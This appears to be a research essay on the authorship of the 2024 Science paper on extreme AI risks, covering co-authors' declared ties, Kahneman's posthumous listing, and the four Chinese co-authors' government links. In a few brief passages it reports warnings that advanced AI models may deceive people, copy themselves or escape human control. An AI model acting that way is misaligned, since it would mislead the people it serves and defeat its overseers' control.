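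Hardly anyone on the author list is known mainly for work on AI's present harms. Maharaj and Krueger probably come closest, having presented their joint paper on the harms of increasingly independent AI systems at a leading academic conference on fairness and accountability. Bengio had also spoken for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data, as O'Brien noted. But none of the prominent critics who thought existential risk was drawing attention away from present harms signed the paper.

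One of those critics, Margaret Mitchell, had already attacked Hinton. Mitchell, who used to help lead Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful position there, particularly after Google pushed out her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. She told O'Brien that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off".

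The 2024 paper does cite this kind of research, including a study of AI's social impact that Mitchell co-wrote. Bengio and colleagues also argue that present and future harms often have similar causes and solutions. But authors can cite people without asking them, so a signature from Mitchell or Bender would have been much better evidence that the two camps could agree on a programme.

### "No participation from industry"

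Russell's claim that the paper was "reasonably free" of influence from vested interests was more careful than the LessWrong co-author's "no participation from industry". The TIME article that quoted Russell also identified Abbeel as president and chief scientist of a robotics company.

When *Science* published the paper in May 2024, seven of its 25 authors had a current or recent tie to a technology company to declare.

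| Author | Declared tie | Type of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Appointment at Google DeepMind | Works for a leading AI developer |
| Jeff Clune | Senior research adviser to Google DeepMind | Advises a leading AI developer |
| Gillian Hadfield | Senior policy adviser to OpenAI, 2018–2023 | Formerly advised a leading AI developer |
| Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems | Executive at another technology firm |
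| Dawn Song | President of Oasis Labs | Executive at another technology firm |
| Pieter Abbeel | Co-founder of Covariant; investment partner at AIX Ventures | Founder and investor |
| Trevor Darrell | Co-founder of Prompt AI | Founder |

If "industry" means technology companies in general, the co-author's phrase is wrong. Abbeel held his post at Covariant when the 2023 version came out, and Hadfield advised OpenAI until sometime that year. The phrase is easier to defend if it means no AI company helped write the text and nobody signed on a company's behalf. All seven are listed on the paper under their universities.

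According to the declaration, Dragan joined Google DeepMind after the manuscript was written. That fits the 2023 version better than the final one, because the authors were still adding references in spring 2024, including Dragan's March 2024 paper with Google DeepMind researchers on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. This doesn't necessarily mean that the company influenced the text, since the organisers seem to have handled the last edits themselves. But Dragan was working for a leading AI developer by the time the paper appeared in *Science*.

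It is unclear which way these ties would have pushed anyone. Bengio and colleagues call for licences, legal liability, and outside auditors with deep access to models from the start of development, which would place a heavy burden on Google DeepMind and OpenAI. On the face of it, Clune and Dragan signed something against the interests of a company they advised or were about to join. Ng's theory that big companies want strict rules would reverse this, but it fits the paper's text poorly. Bengio and colleagues reserve the closest scrutiny for systems "trained on billion-dollar supercomputers" and ask regulators to spare small, predictable models undue bureaucracy. Most products of firms like Covariant and Mobileye would probably escape the strictest rules too, so their founders and executives had little to gain or lose directly.

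The declarations in the authors' own copy of the paper list nothing for Hinton. He had worked at Google until May 2023, and O'Brien reported that month that Hinton had invested in Cohere, Gomez's AI company. He may have sold the stake before the paper came out. If he still held it, he had a financial interest in an AI developer, though its chief executive publicly disagreed with him. Some dissenters had such interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which released its models openly and would have had reason to dislike licensing.

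Ties to government, non-profits and research funders could also cause bias. Krueger had been a research director at the British government's AI taskforce in 2023 and had since joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit. Acharya had moved from one think tank, IAPS, to another, RAND, where Brauner also had a post. Bengio, Clune, Hadfield and McIlraith declared research chairs from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Apart from these chairs, the declarations don't cover research funding, so readers can't tell from them how much of the money came from philanthropists already worried about extreme risks.

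Many of the authors also stood to benefit from one of the paper's main requests, that public funders spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Some of that money would go to university groups like theirs. Researchers in most fields think their subject deserves more funding, so this is no sign of bad faith. But academics have a vested interest here that companies mostly don't, and keeping industry off the author list doesn't remove it.

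## Why are a psychologist and a historian among the authors?

Neither Daniel Kahneman nor Yuval Noah Harari was an AI researcher, so their names are the hardest on the list to explain. For the same reason, they had less to gain than most of their co-authors from bigger budgets for AI safety. Kahneman was a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics for bringing research on how people decide under uncertainty into the field. Harari is a historian who wrote *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*, bestsellers about humanity's past and future. The best available evidence for why the organisers wanted them is what they had already said about AI and how well it fits the paper.

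### Kahneman on machines and human judgement

Kahneman had been talking about AI for years before October 2023. His best-known idea divides thinking into fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. At Davos in January 2017, he marvelled at a program's victory at the board game Go, according to Fortune (2017). He considered Go a game of intuition, so AI seemed to be "mimicking intuitive skills in System 1".

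AI researchers borrowed the distinction. *Meeting of the Minds*, a report on a 2020 AI conference, describes Bengio, the paper's first author, comparing deep learning's results to System 1 thinking and hoping to build systems capable of System 2. A year later, Kahneman was an invited speaker at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (*A Conversation on Human and Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Kahneman also held a fellowship at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Harari and Shai Shalev-Shwartz work. Any of these links could have led to an invitation to join the paper, but that is a guess.

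Kahneman made his fullest statement on the subject at an economics conference in September 2017. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019), he called himself "an outsider" and admitted that he hadn't understood most of the previous day's talks. But he said that the brain is a computer "made of meat" and that he saw no reason to set limits on what AI can do. He was also struck that AI kept advancing faster than people expected.

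Kahneman's main argument was about noise, meaning random variation in judgement. People shown the same thing twice often give two different answers. He described research in which clinicians made many predictions, and researchers built a simple equation to predict each clinician's judgements (not the outcomes themselves). The equation predicted the outcomes better than the clinician did, because it had no random variation. Kahneman concluded that people should "replace humans by algorithms whenever possible", and that where they can't, they should have human judges follow a fixed process so that they behave more like an algorithm.

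The first half of that advice only partly conflicts with the *Science* paper. The paper warns that companies, governments and militaries may hand important roles to AI and cut back on human checks, but it is about autonomous systems that pursue goals, while Kahneman's evidence came from simple formulas for narrow predictions. The second half fits the paper's call for safety cases, whose fixed structure means that a regulator doesn't have to trust the engineers' confidence. Kahneman gave institutions similar advice in a 2022 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, titled "Try to design an approach to making a judgment ...". He would probably have liked the passage on safety cases, though there is no evidence that he suggested it.

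### Could someone who distrusted AI forecasts sign the paper?

In August 2022 Kahneman predicted that AI would overtake people before long "because it learns faster" (Bloomberg Línea, *AI Will One Day Make Better Decisions than CEOs*, 2022). He was warier by April 2023, when Walker asked him in a podcast interview, *Daniel Kahneman* (2023), whether AI would reduce human bias. Kahneman answered with a Hebrew saying that prophecy was given to fools, and said that forecasting AI "makes very little sense".

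He was fairly sure that if a human and an AI did the same job about equally well, such as a doctor working with a diagnostic program, the arrangement wouldn't last. AIs can learn from one another's experience, so the program would soon be better than the doctor. He wouldn't speculate about how humans might control AI, telling Walker, "I wouldn't venture to go there."

Six months after that interview, Kahneman's name was on a paper about controlling AI. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody knows for certain how AI will develop. They ask governments to take the possibility of very powerful systems seriously, and propose rules that tighten if AI advances quickly and relax if it doesn't. Someone who thinks AI forecasts are nearly worthless can support all of that. Kahneman also agreed with Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare events, that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of extreme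 outcomes and that their consequences can be enormous. That view is close to the paper's argument that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

Elsewhere in the interview, Kahneman said of financial bubbles that people "extrapolate much too easily" and expect trends to last longer than they probably will. The paper opens with three annual trends: investment in training the best models triples, AI chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient. Sceptics could fairly quote Kahneman against his own paper, although he allowed that some kinds of progress are safe to extrapolate.

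### Harari's warnings

Harari was already publicly pessimistic about AI, so anyone inviting him in autumn 2023 would have had a good idea of his views. In March he had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. In September, six weeks before the first version of the paper came out, Fortune (2023) covered his warning at the CogX technology festival that AI was an alien threat that could wipe out humanity. The same article reported that more than 1,300 experts had tried the month before to calm fears of "evil robot overlords", and that Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, had called existing language models "quite stupid".

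Harari's *Sapiens* argues that large numbers of strangers can cooperate because they believe the same stories, such as those about money, nations and gods. The paper comes closest to this idea in its warning that AI could "weaken our shared understanding of reality that is foundational to society". Harari may have influenced that sentence, but many people who write about misinformation have made the same point without him.

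Yuval Noah Harari's only recorded comment on the finished paper is a quotation that the University of Oxford sent to journalists. In it he warned that AI "may escape our control and endanger the survival of our species", and joked grimly that evolution was moving on to the "extinction of the smartest". Unlike the paper, his quotation contains no hope and no recommendations. In hers, Gillian Hadfield defends the paper's request to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety.

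The paper's 95 references include nothing by Harari or Kahneman. That is only weak evidence that they contributed little, because the paper doesn't cite Hinton or Yao either.

### Expertise and fame

The case for including a psychologist is fairly strong, because much of the paper is about human behaviour. Bengio and colleagues worry that developers will cut corners out of "competition and overconfidence", and that AI systems could win people's trust and influence decision-makers. Kahneman had thought about both problems. At the 2017 conference he disagreed with Yann LeCun, who had said humans would always prefer emotional contact with other humans. Kahneman thought it "extremely easy" to make things that people respond to emotionally, such as an expressive, baby-shaped face. He was cheerful about this, and imagined many old people preferring friendly robots to their own children as carers.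 But if he was right, it would also be easy for an AI to manipulate people, and a psychologist can judge that risk better than a computer vision specialist can.

Kahneman also had a method for thinking about uncertain projects. He treated a problem as one of a class of similar problems, and tried more than one class if the choice wasn't obvious. He told Walker a story behind this lesson. About fifty years earlier, he and some colleagues were writing a school textbook, and he asked each of them to write down when they would finish. All the answers fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the expert couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven or eight years.

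The lessons history offers for AI depend heavily on which earlier technologies it is compared with. The history of most new technologies is fairly reassuring, but that of nuclear power and drugs supports strict oversight. Bengio and colleagues draw lessons from the second group, but they also insist that AI is unlike any other technology because it can act and develop ideas by itself. If they are right, no earlier technology is a very good comparison.

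Harari's expertise was less relevant. A historian can describe how societies coped with earlier upheavals, but the paper contains almost no history, and its central claims are about machines that don't exist yet. His main asset was his huge audience. The press office was open about this and introduced him as a "world-leading public intellectual". It called Kahneman "the world's most-cited economist", although he was a psychologist.

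The obvious objection to including a psychologist and a historian is that other people knew more about the paper's subject. Bengio and colleagues borrow heavily from aviation, medical devices and defence software, but the author list includes no specialist in the safety of any of these. Even on forecasting, Kahneman referred Walker to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford as the expert on reference classes, and to Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers for experiments on prediction. Any of them might have contributed more to a paper about preparing for uncertain risks, but few newspaper readers would have recognised their names.

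### The dispute over Kahneman's name

Kahneman died on 27 March 2024, aged 90 (KUT, *Remembering Daniel Kahneman*, 2024). *Science* published the paper nearly eight weeks later and listed him as an author.

A reader on LessWrong was uneasy about Kahneman being listed as a co-author. The reader argued that, by the standards of scientific publishing, someone who isn't alive to consent to the final text can't really be its co-author. The reader acknowledged that the authors might have written most of the paper by the time Kahneman gave his input, but saw some chance that the final version said things he wouldn't have endorsed.

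A co-author replied that Kahneman had died shortly before the paper was ready. The co-author said he had approved the version that followed peer review, before the journal's editors sent their comments, and therefore everything of substance. Keeping him on the list seemed clearly right to this co-author. According to the Alignment Forum reply about the final edits, the authors had also looked into academic norms and concluded that including him was probably standard.

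Another LessWrong reader thought the answer depended on what authorship means. It would be wrong to drop Kahneman because he had died if he had done serious work on the paper, but his consent to the wording mattered more if his name mainly signalled agreement. The first reader accepted the distinction but doubted that Kahneman had been a major contributor, and so saw his role as mostly endorsement. For people who did serious work and then died, the first reader wanted a footnote saying so and warning that they might not endorse everything in the final version.

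That's a good distinction, and it makes the timing more important. A person's finished work remains after they die, but they agreed only to the words they read.

The authors altered the paper after his death, at least in its references. Their own copy cites the one-sentence statement on extinction from 2023, using a web page they accessed on 1 May 2024, five weeks after he died. This citation added no new idea. The abstract also differs slightly between versions. In the authors' copy, it mentions a lack of consensus about "how exactly" extreme risks arise and how to manage them, while in *Science* it mentions only how to manage them. It's unclear when that change happened. Most co-authors would accept such an edit without much thought, although it removes an admission that experts disagree.

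### What the rules on authorship require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes the best-known authorship rules in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. *Science* had its own version in a 2020 copy of its *Authorship Form and Statement of Conflicts of Interest*, though the journal may have revised it before 2024. An author has to meet every condition on whichever list applies.

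| Condition | ICMJE | Science | What is known about Kahneman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Substantial contribution to the conception or design, or to the data | Substantial contribution to the conception, data or software, or drafting or substantially revising the text | Acknowledgements praise his "remarkable contributions" without describing them |
| Writing | Drafting or critical review, required of everyone | One of several ways to meet the condition above | Nothing |
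| Approval | The version to be published | The submitted version, and any substantially modified version that involves the author's contribution | Approved the version after peer review, according to a co-author |
| Accountability | All aspects of the work | The author's own part, and making sure that someone investigates questions about the rest | He could agree to this while alive, but can't answer questions now |

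Read literally, the ICMJE rule requires an approval that Kahneman didn't give, because he never approved the final edits. But if the reply on the Alignment Forum is right, neither did most of the living authors. The problem would then be how the organisers finished the paper, and would have little to do with his death. *Science* required less than the ICMJE, and Kahneman met its condition if the co-author's account is accurate and the last edits were minor.

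The looser wording closely follows a proposal by McNutt, Bradford and colleagues (2018) in *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication*. Bradford worked for the *Science* journals. *Perish or Publish Dilemma*, a review of authorship problems, notes that the proposal merges ICMJE's first two conditions, so that drafting or revising becomes one of several possible roles.

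Neither set of rules mentions authors who die. Retraction Watch's *Highly cited scientist published dozens of papers after his death* (2024) found no clear consensus among the bodies that advise journals. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) has discussed an author who died after seeing the accepted version but before signing the journal's forms. Its forum thought it reasonable to keep the name and suggested a footnote with the date of death. Kahneman's case is a little harder because he hadn't seen the final text.

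The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities has a more closely matching policy for the journals it publishes in its field. Under its *Policy on Journal Article Author Incapacity or Death*, death during peer review or publication doesn't by itself cancel authorship if the person had already given the journal the relevant declarations. The corresponding author must also attest that the person met the definition of an author and that all the other authors agree. The policy doesn't bind *Science*, but it supports the co-author's claim that keeping Kahneman as an author was normal practice.

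Several advisers recommend mentioning an author's death in the paper itself. The American Chemical Society asks for a note with the date, according to Retraction Watch, and a German guide, Wissenschaftliche Integrität's *What to do in the case of an author passing away*, also recommends a statement. Bengio and colleagues thanked Kahneman "in gratitude and remembrance", which tells readers that he had died, but they didn't say when he died or which version he had approved. One more sentence with those details would have addressed most of the LessWrong reader's complaint.

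So Kahneman's death didn't disqualify him, and he probably met the journal's condition on approval. We can't tell whether he did enough work to qualify under the rules, because nobody has published what he did. Helgesson, Bülow and colleagues (2019), in *Authorship and the deceased*, argue that journals may list the dead in some circumstances, but not to honour an appreciated colleague. In the full paper, *Should the deceased be listed as authors?*, they say the justification is stronger the more someone was involved in the research and writing. In the acknowledgement, Kahneman's coauthors praise his contributions to the paper and to "humanity's cumulative knowledge and wisdom" in the same sentence. People writing a tribute wouldn't point out that a colleague did very little, so this is weak evidence of how much he did.

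### Endorsement and contribution among 25 authors

The same uncertainty applies to Harari and most of the other authors, even though they were alive to approve the paper. The article is only four pages long, which left little for each of its 25 authors to write.

The *Science* form lists 14 kinds of contribution for each author to tick. One is "review and editing", which includes commenting on a draft, so a useful remark about one paragraph would probably count. The conditions for authorship are stricter. For an opinion article, where data and software hardly matter, they require a substantial contribution to the paper's conception or a substantial revision of its text. Someone who only read the paper and agreed with it shouldn't be an author under the journal's rules. Commentary authors can skip the form's questions about data and materials, but they must still meet these conditions.

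McNutt and colleagues define guest authorship as crediting people for their stature when they made no substantive contribution. They had in mind senior people within an organisation, such as the head of a laboratory, but a celebrity from outside would raise the same problem. There is no evidence that Kahneman, Harari or anyone else on the list was a guest author, and no published evidence that would rule it out. Neither the authors' copy of the paper nor the 2023 version includes a statement of who did what.

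Leaving out such a statement isn't improper. ICMJE notes that some journals publish one "at least for original research", and a Policy Forum article isn't original research. If *Science* still used its form in 2024, it should have a checklist from each author on file.

Readers of an opinion article, though, have good reason to want to know both who developed the argument and which eminent people agree with it, and they can't separate the two from a single list of names. The ICMJE recommends listing contributors who don't qualify as authors in the acknowledgements, describing what they did, and getting their written permission, because readers may assume that they endorse the text. The organisers could have listed only the people who did the work as authors and named everyone else as supporters. Kahneman could then have appeared as a supporter who approved the peer-reviewed version before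 he died. Apart from the tribute, that approval is all that anyone has said publicly about his part in the paper.

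## Who are the four Chinese co-authors, and for whom do they speak?

Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi (the paper lists the last two as Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao) signed as academics and held senior posts at Chinese universities. At least two also advised the Chinese government. This makes their signatures harder to interpret than a Toronto professor's, because they could have been saying what they believed, what they thought the government would tolerate, or both.

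### Andrew Yao

Yao is China's only Turing Award winner. He taught at American universities for many years before joining Tsinghua in 2004, and later gave up his US citizenship, as Ling reported in *President Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao who renounced US citizenship*. In 2023 he was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, and by June 2024 also of its new College of AI. Tsinghua's elite undergraduate computing programme, the Yao Class, is named after him. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a feeder for some of the country's leading AI start-ups. So he has helped to train many of the people who build Chinese AI.

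Speaking for himself, Yao has gone further than the paper. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that humans suddenly knew how to make "a new species" far stronger than themselves, and that if nobody did anything, "we are going to be eliminated". Bengio and colleagues wrote only that unchecked AI development could end in extinction. A year later Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that wants international limits on AI. He gave the 2024 speech in China, at a conference partly about government policy, so his warnings weren't only for foreigners.

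In August 2024 The Economist described an elite group of scientists who were arguing against faster AI development in China. It cited a letter that President Xi Jinping had sent Yao in June as a sign that Xi valued him. The letter is good evidence of Xi's esteem, but not evidence that he shared Yao's fears. Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024) explains that Xi was answering a letter in which Yao had described his two decades of teaching and research. In the full Chinese text, *习近平给中国科学院院士、清华大学教授姚期智的回信* (Xi, 2024), Xi thanks Yao for turning love of his country into service and asks him to keep training innovative people and to help China become self-reliant in science and technology. Xi does not mention AI, and self-reliance is, if anything, a reason to build it faster.

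The date of Xi's letter to Yao is more informative than its wording. Xi wrote it on 11 June, three weeks after *Science* published the paper, so signing the paper evidently hadn't damaged Yao's good standing. Yao told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that Xi's encouragement made him feel a heavier responsibility. He gave his speech about elimination a few weeks later.

### Ya-Qin Zhang

Zhang ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and was president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, until 2019. He then became the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He still held that post in October 2023, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

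In his best-known remark on the subject, Zhang compared AI to nuclear technology in 2023 and said that, given the choice, humankind might have done best not to discover uranium and radium. Wasil and Durgin (2024) translated the remark in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, which collects statements by experts in both countries. Zhang also helped convene the Ditchley Park meeting and later served as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

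Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University, however, works to put AI to use. A Chinese text from the institute puts true general AI perhaps ten or twenty years away, roughly the same timescale as the paper. It lists several trends, including models that plan their own tasks, write code and produce the next version of themselves. Bengio and colleagues treat the same abilities as a reason for alarm. Zhang could consistently hold both views, as many people at Western AI companies do.

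### Xue Lan

Xue is a policy scholar and has the closest known government ties of the four. In 2023 he was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and of Schwarzman College, where about 80% of students in the master's programme come from outside China. He still held both posts in April 2026, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China.

Xue has mostly spoken in public about institutions rather than extinction. But by mid-2025 he had signed two of the three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series that began at Ditchley, and both warn of existential risks. He also led the drafting of a July 2024 report in which several Chinese institutions called AI safety a global public good. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he described the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI as "fragmented and not as effective as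 they should be". MIRI counts Xue among the Chinese experts who have spoken of superhuman AI's "deadly potential", but the only comment of his it quotes is the one about agreements.

### Gao Qiqi

Gao is the least known of the four outside China. He is a political scientist who in 2023 headed the political science institute at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. According to an author biography from the Dutch bookseller Donner, he also ran the university's institute for AI and big-data indices and was vice-chairman of a professional committee on cybersecurity strategy and law. He has since moved to Fudan University, also in Shanghai. His staff page there, *加快数字化发展与建设数字中国的政治保障研究* (2025), lists a project on the political conditions for building a "digital China", funded by the national social science fund.

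Gao's signature on the paper seems to be the clearest public sign that he worries about extreme AI risks. His expertise in how the Chinese state uses and regulates digital technology would have been a good reason to invite him. He also served on a government committee with Xue, which is the most visible link between him and the other Chinese authors. The organisers may have found him that way, though nobody has said so.

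### What the advisory roles allow

The committee, usually translated as the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, belonged to China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Concordia AI listed Xue and Gao as members in October 2023. Gao's biography lists him as one of eight members, and Singer and colleagues write that Xue had chaired it. In 2021 the committee published ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Singer and colleagues regard this as the first significant appearance of worries about catastrophic AI risks in Chinese policy.

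A seat on such a committee lets an academic draft principles and present ideas to officials, but not issue or enforce binding rules on AI. Those rules come from government bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet.

Singer and colleagues also call Xue "an important external adviser to the powerful State Council", China's cabinet. As an outside adviser, he heads no ministry and has no authority to commit the cabinet to anything. It is unclear from this description how often ministers follow his advice.

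These professors probably have more influence than their formal powers give them. According to Singer and colleagues, academics are often the main source of policy ideas for China's leaders because they bring technical knowledge and foreign perspectives. But university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. Academics who want to keep being heard therefore have a reason to stay within limits.

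The *Science* paper's competing-interest declaration includes none of this. It lists David Krueger's former job at the British government's AI taskforce but doesn't mention any of the four Chinese authors. Xue and Gao may not have thought that a ministry's expert committee counted as an interest. It should have counted, because the paper asks governments to regulate AI and assesses what they have done so far.

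### What the paper says about China

China appears once in the main text, where Bengio and colleagues list it with the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom as "key players" that have held discussions and introduced first guidelines or regulations. They call these steps positive but say the rules are often voluntary, apply in few places, and exempt high-risk areas such as the military. They don't single out any government for praise or blame.

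Their Chinese example is the set of interim measures on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration published in July 2023. Under these measures, companies must evaluate their systems, but Singer and colleagues write that the evaluations focus primarily on preventing politically sensitive content. That October, a draft technical standard for the evaluations listed 31 security problems in five categories, as Concordia AI reported, and one category was content that violates "socialist core values". So the paper credits China with a step on frontier AI without mentioning that the rule is largely about censorship. Four pages leave little room for such detail, but this omission flatters Beijing. (The rules later covered more of the paper's concerns. Requirements that Wasil and Durgin quote from 2024 tell companies to be cautious with models that can deceive humans or copy themselves.)

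The phrase "agile governance" appears only in the reference list, in the titles of Xue's two articles about keeping laws up to date. Few governments would dispute that aim. The Chinese government also uses the phrase officially. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced six days before the 2023 version of the paper came out, calls for "agile governance" and for testing systems according to their level of risk.

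Some of the paper's other proposals would require much more of Beijing. China already made companies register algorithms and undergo security reviews, but Concordia AI noted that these rules didn't focus on the safety of frontier systems. The paper's call for outside auditors goes well beyond them. Bengio and colleagues also warn of "pervasive surveillance" without saying who would carry it out.

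Xue's institute translated the full paper, including that warning, into Chinese. A university website published the translation alongside the English on 27 May 2024, under the headline *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (Tsinghua University, 2024). The translators kept the passages on surveillance and human extinction but weakened several others.

| Wording in *Science* | Chinese version, translated literally |
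|---|---|
| "pervasive surveillance" | "surveillance that is everywhere" |
| Regulators should mandate "whistleblower protections, incident reporting" | Left out |
| Regulators "can and should require" access for outside auditors | Regulators "can require" it |
| Governments must be prepared to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems | Governments must be prepared to "manage" it |
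| Governments must be prepared to "halt" development and deployment | Governments must be prepared to "suspend" them |
| Frontier systems are "trained on billion-dollar supercomputers" | Left out |

Careless translation explains the changes in the Chinese version about as well as censorship does. The translators dropped the mention of whistleblowers, but they also dropped a harmless phrase about supercomputers, and they printed the English above each Chinese paragraph, where anyone could compare the two.

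A subtler problem is that the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. An official could read the paper's request for a third of AI research budgets and agree that *anquan* deserves the money, while thinking of controls on political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about the growing belief in the West that Chinese and Western views on AI safety are converging.

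### How freely could they sign?

People in these positions probably wouldn't knowingly sign something that Beijing strongly opposed. Logogram's essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that savvy experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines, and that a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But it argues that experts have considerable leeway to comment on their own subjects where the leadership hasn't settled on a position. Their comments in those cases are some guide to what they think.

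Extreme AI risk was probably still that kind of subject in October 2023. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), found that concern grew first among China's elite scientists and only later seemed to spread among top policymakers. If the scientists had merely been passing on the government's message, the concern should have appeared among policymakers first.

Logogram also doubts that Chinese experts' warnings are mainly a show for foreigners, because most of those it examined were in Chinese and aimed at Chinese audiences. This argument is weaker for an English article in an American journal, although Tsinghua's translation and Yao's Shanghai speech help support it. Logogram also suggests that some experts may speak about AI safety to join a global class of technical visionaries, though Yao, at least, hardly needed the status.

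The paper doesn't show how free the four were. It doesn't discuss the conduct of particular states. The four may have had to be careful about that subject, but the other 21 authors also had a reason to avoid it, because they wanted as many governments as possible to adopt their proposals. The paper doesn't criticise the United States by name either, though most of the leading AI companies are American.

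The signatories committed only themselves, and only to supporting a set of recommendations. China's government took its own position a week after the first version came out, when it joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. A Chinese vice minister attended the Bletchley summit and could speak for Beijing, which Xue could not do in *Science*. Still, the four names are evidence of what Beijing would tolerate. Well-connected academics with a lot to lose judged it safe to warn of human extinction and to ask governments to be ready to halt AI development, and Yao and Xue kept their posts.

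### Are they a minority in China?

Wasil and Durgin write that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars has expressed concern about existential risks from AI. That may well be right, but their study couldn't measure how common the concern is, because they searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and gave priority to senior people. They warned that the result was neither systematic nor comprehensive. Singer and colleagues also use the word "minority", but to describe the place of CnAISDA, the safety network that Yao and Xue helped to build, within Chinese AI policy, rather than what researchers believe.

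The four face strong competition for influence, at least in policy. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes a group of advisers who believe AI can solve China's economic problems and want it to develop quickly. The sceptics in the report worry about jobs and wasted money as well as safety, so even people who want China to slow down may not be thinking about loss of control.

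The worried group is certainly larger than four. Logogram profiles three other prominent scientists:

- Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.
- Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance at the same rate as capabilities.
- Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

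Two of the four run major state-backed laboratories, so they are hardly a fringe group. But a list of eminent people can't show how many ordinary researchers agree with them, in China or in the West. Concern about AI risks also doesn't always lead to safety research. According to Logogram, Zhou's laboratory has been a major producer of such research, but Huang's academy has not.

Some of the group's language has since reached the top of the government. In its 2021 norms, Xue's committee called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Beijing repeated the demand in its initiative of October 2023, and in July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that countries must "forestall loss of control" and keep AI "always under human control". Xue's committee may have helped to spread the idea, but it wasn't the only possible source, since Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had led work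 on principles for controllable AI in 2019. Beijing's use of this language also doesn't mean that it has accepted the paper's programme. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues judged that the leadership's immediate priority was still economic growth through AI, and that CnAISDA had yet to turn its international standing into safety rules at home.

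## How was the joint Chinese and Western authorship read as a diplomatic signal?

Supporters of the *Science* paper saw its joint Chinese and Western authorship as a sign that the two sides could cooperate on AI safety, though few wrote about it at length. Hardly anyone has published a criticism of the joint authorship itself. Most sceptics have written about Chinese statements on AI safety in general, or about talks between the governments. Their arguments are relevant because the paper is one of the statements optimists cite.

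### What Western readers hoped for

The most detailed hopeful reading is a LessWrong comment on the 2023 version by Bengio and colleagues. The commenter especially liked the collaboration between Chinese and Western scientists, and was frustrated with people who answered calls to slow down or regulate AI with "but China will get there first!" The commenter wrote that China already regulated AI more than the West did, and that there was no arms race, but people could start one by insisting it existed.

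Whether the joint authorship could help slow a race depends on what each country wants. If each would prefer to go slowly as long as the other did too, both might still race out of fear, and good evidence that the other side shared their worries could calm them. But if each would rather race whatever the other does, because a lead in AI is worth so much, shared worries won't change anything. Bengio and colleagues seem closer to the second view. They wrote that without proper governance "companies and countries may seek a competitive edge" while cutting corners on safety. To prevent this, they wanted national institutions that could help bring about international agreements, rather than relying on goodwill. Four professors' signatures are evidence of what those professors fear, but only indirect evidence of what Beijing would do.

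The commenter also hoped the signatures would prompt the Chinese government to consult its own researchers, and not to dismiss the subject as a "crazy Western thing". The commenter had the impression that people in China didn't discuss technical AI risk much, but this was out of date, because Beijing already had a trusted Chinese adviser who took the danger seriously. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a 2021 paper co-written by Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory. The 2021 paper warned that if an AI system repeatedly improved itself until it far surpassed humans, the result would be catastrophic unless people had taken sufficient countermeasures. Gao Wen was then the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership.

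Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation, gave a more formal version of the hopeful reading in its English-language newsletter, which is better evidence of what foreigners were told than of the paper's reception in China. It grouped the paper with the Ditchley Park statement and said that both highlighted "agreement on frontier AI risks" and on how to reduce them. But it treated the Ditchley meeting as more diplomatically important. It covered the meeting under international governance and argued that the Chinese conveners' standing would make the proposals more appealing in China. It summarised the paper under expert views and drew no such conclusion. Concordia AI also helps to convene discussions of AI safety in China and had a representative at the Bletchley summit, so it stood to benefit from such agreement.

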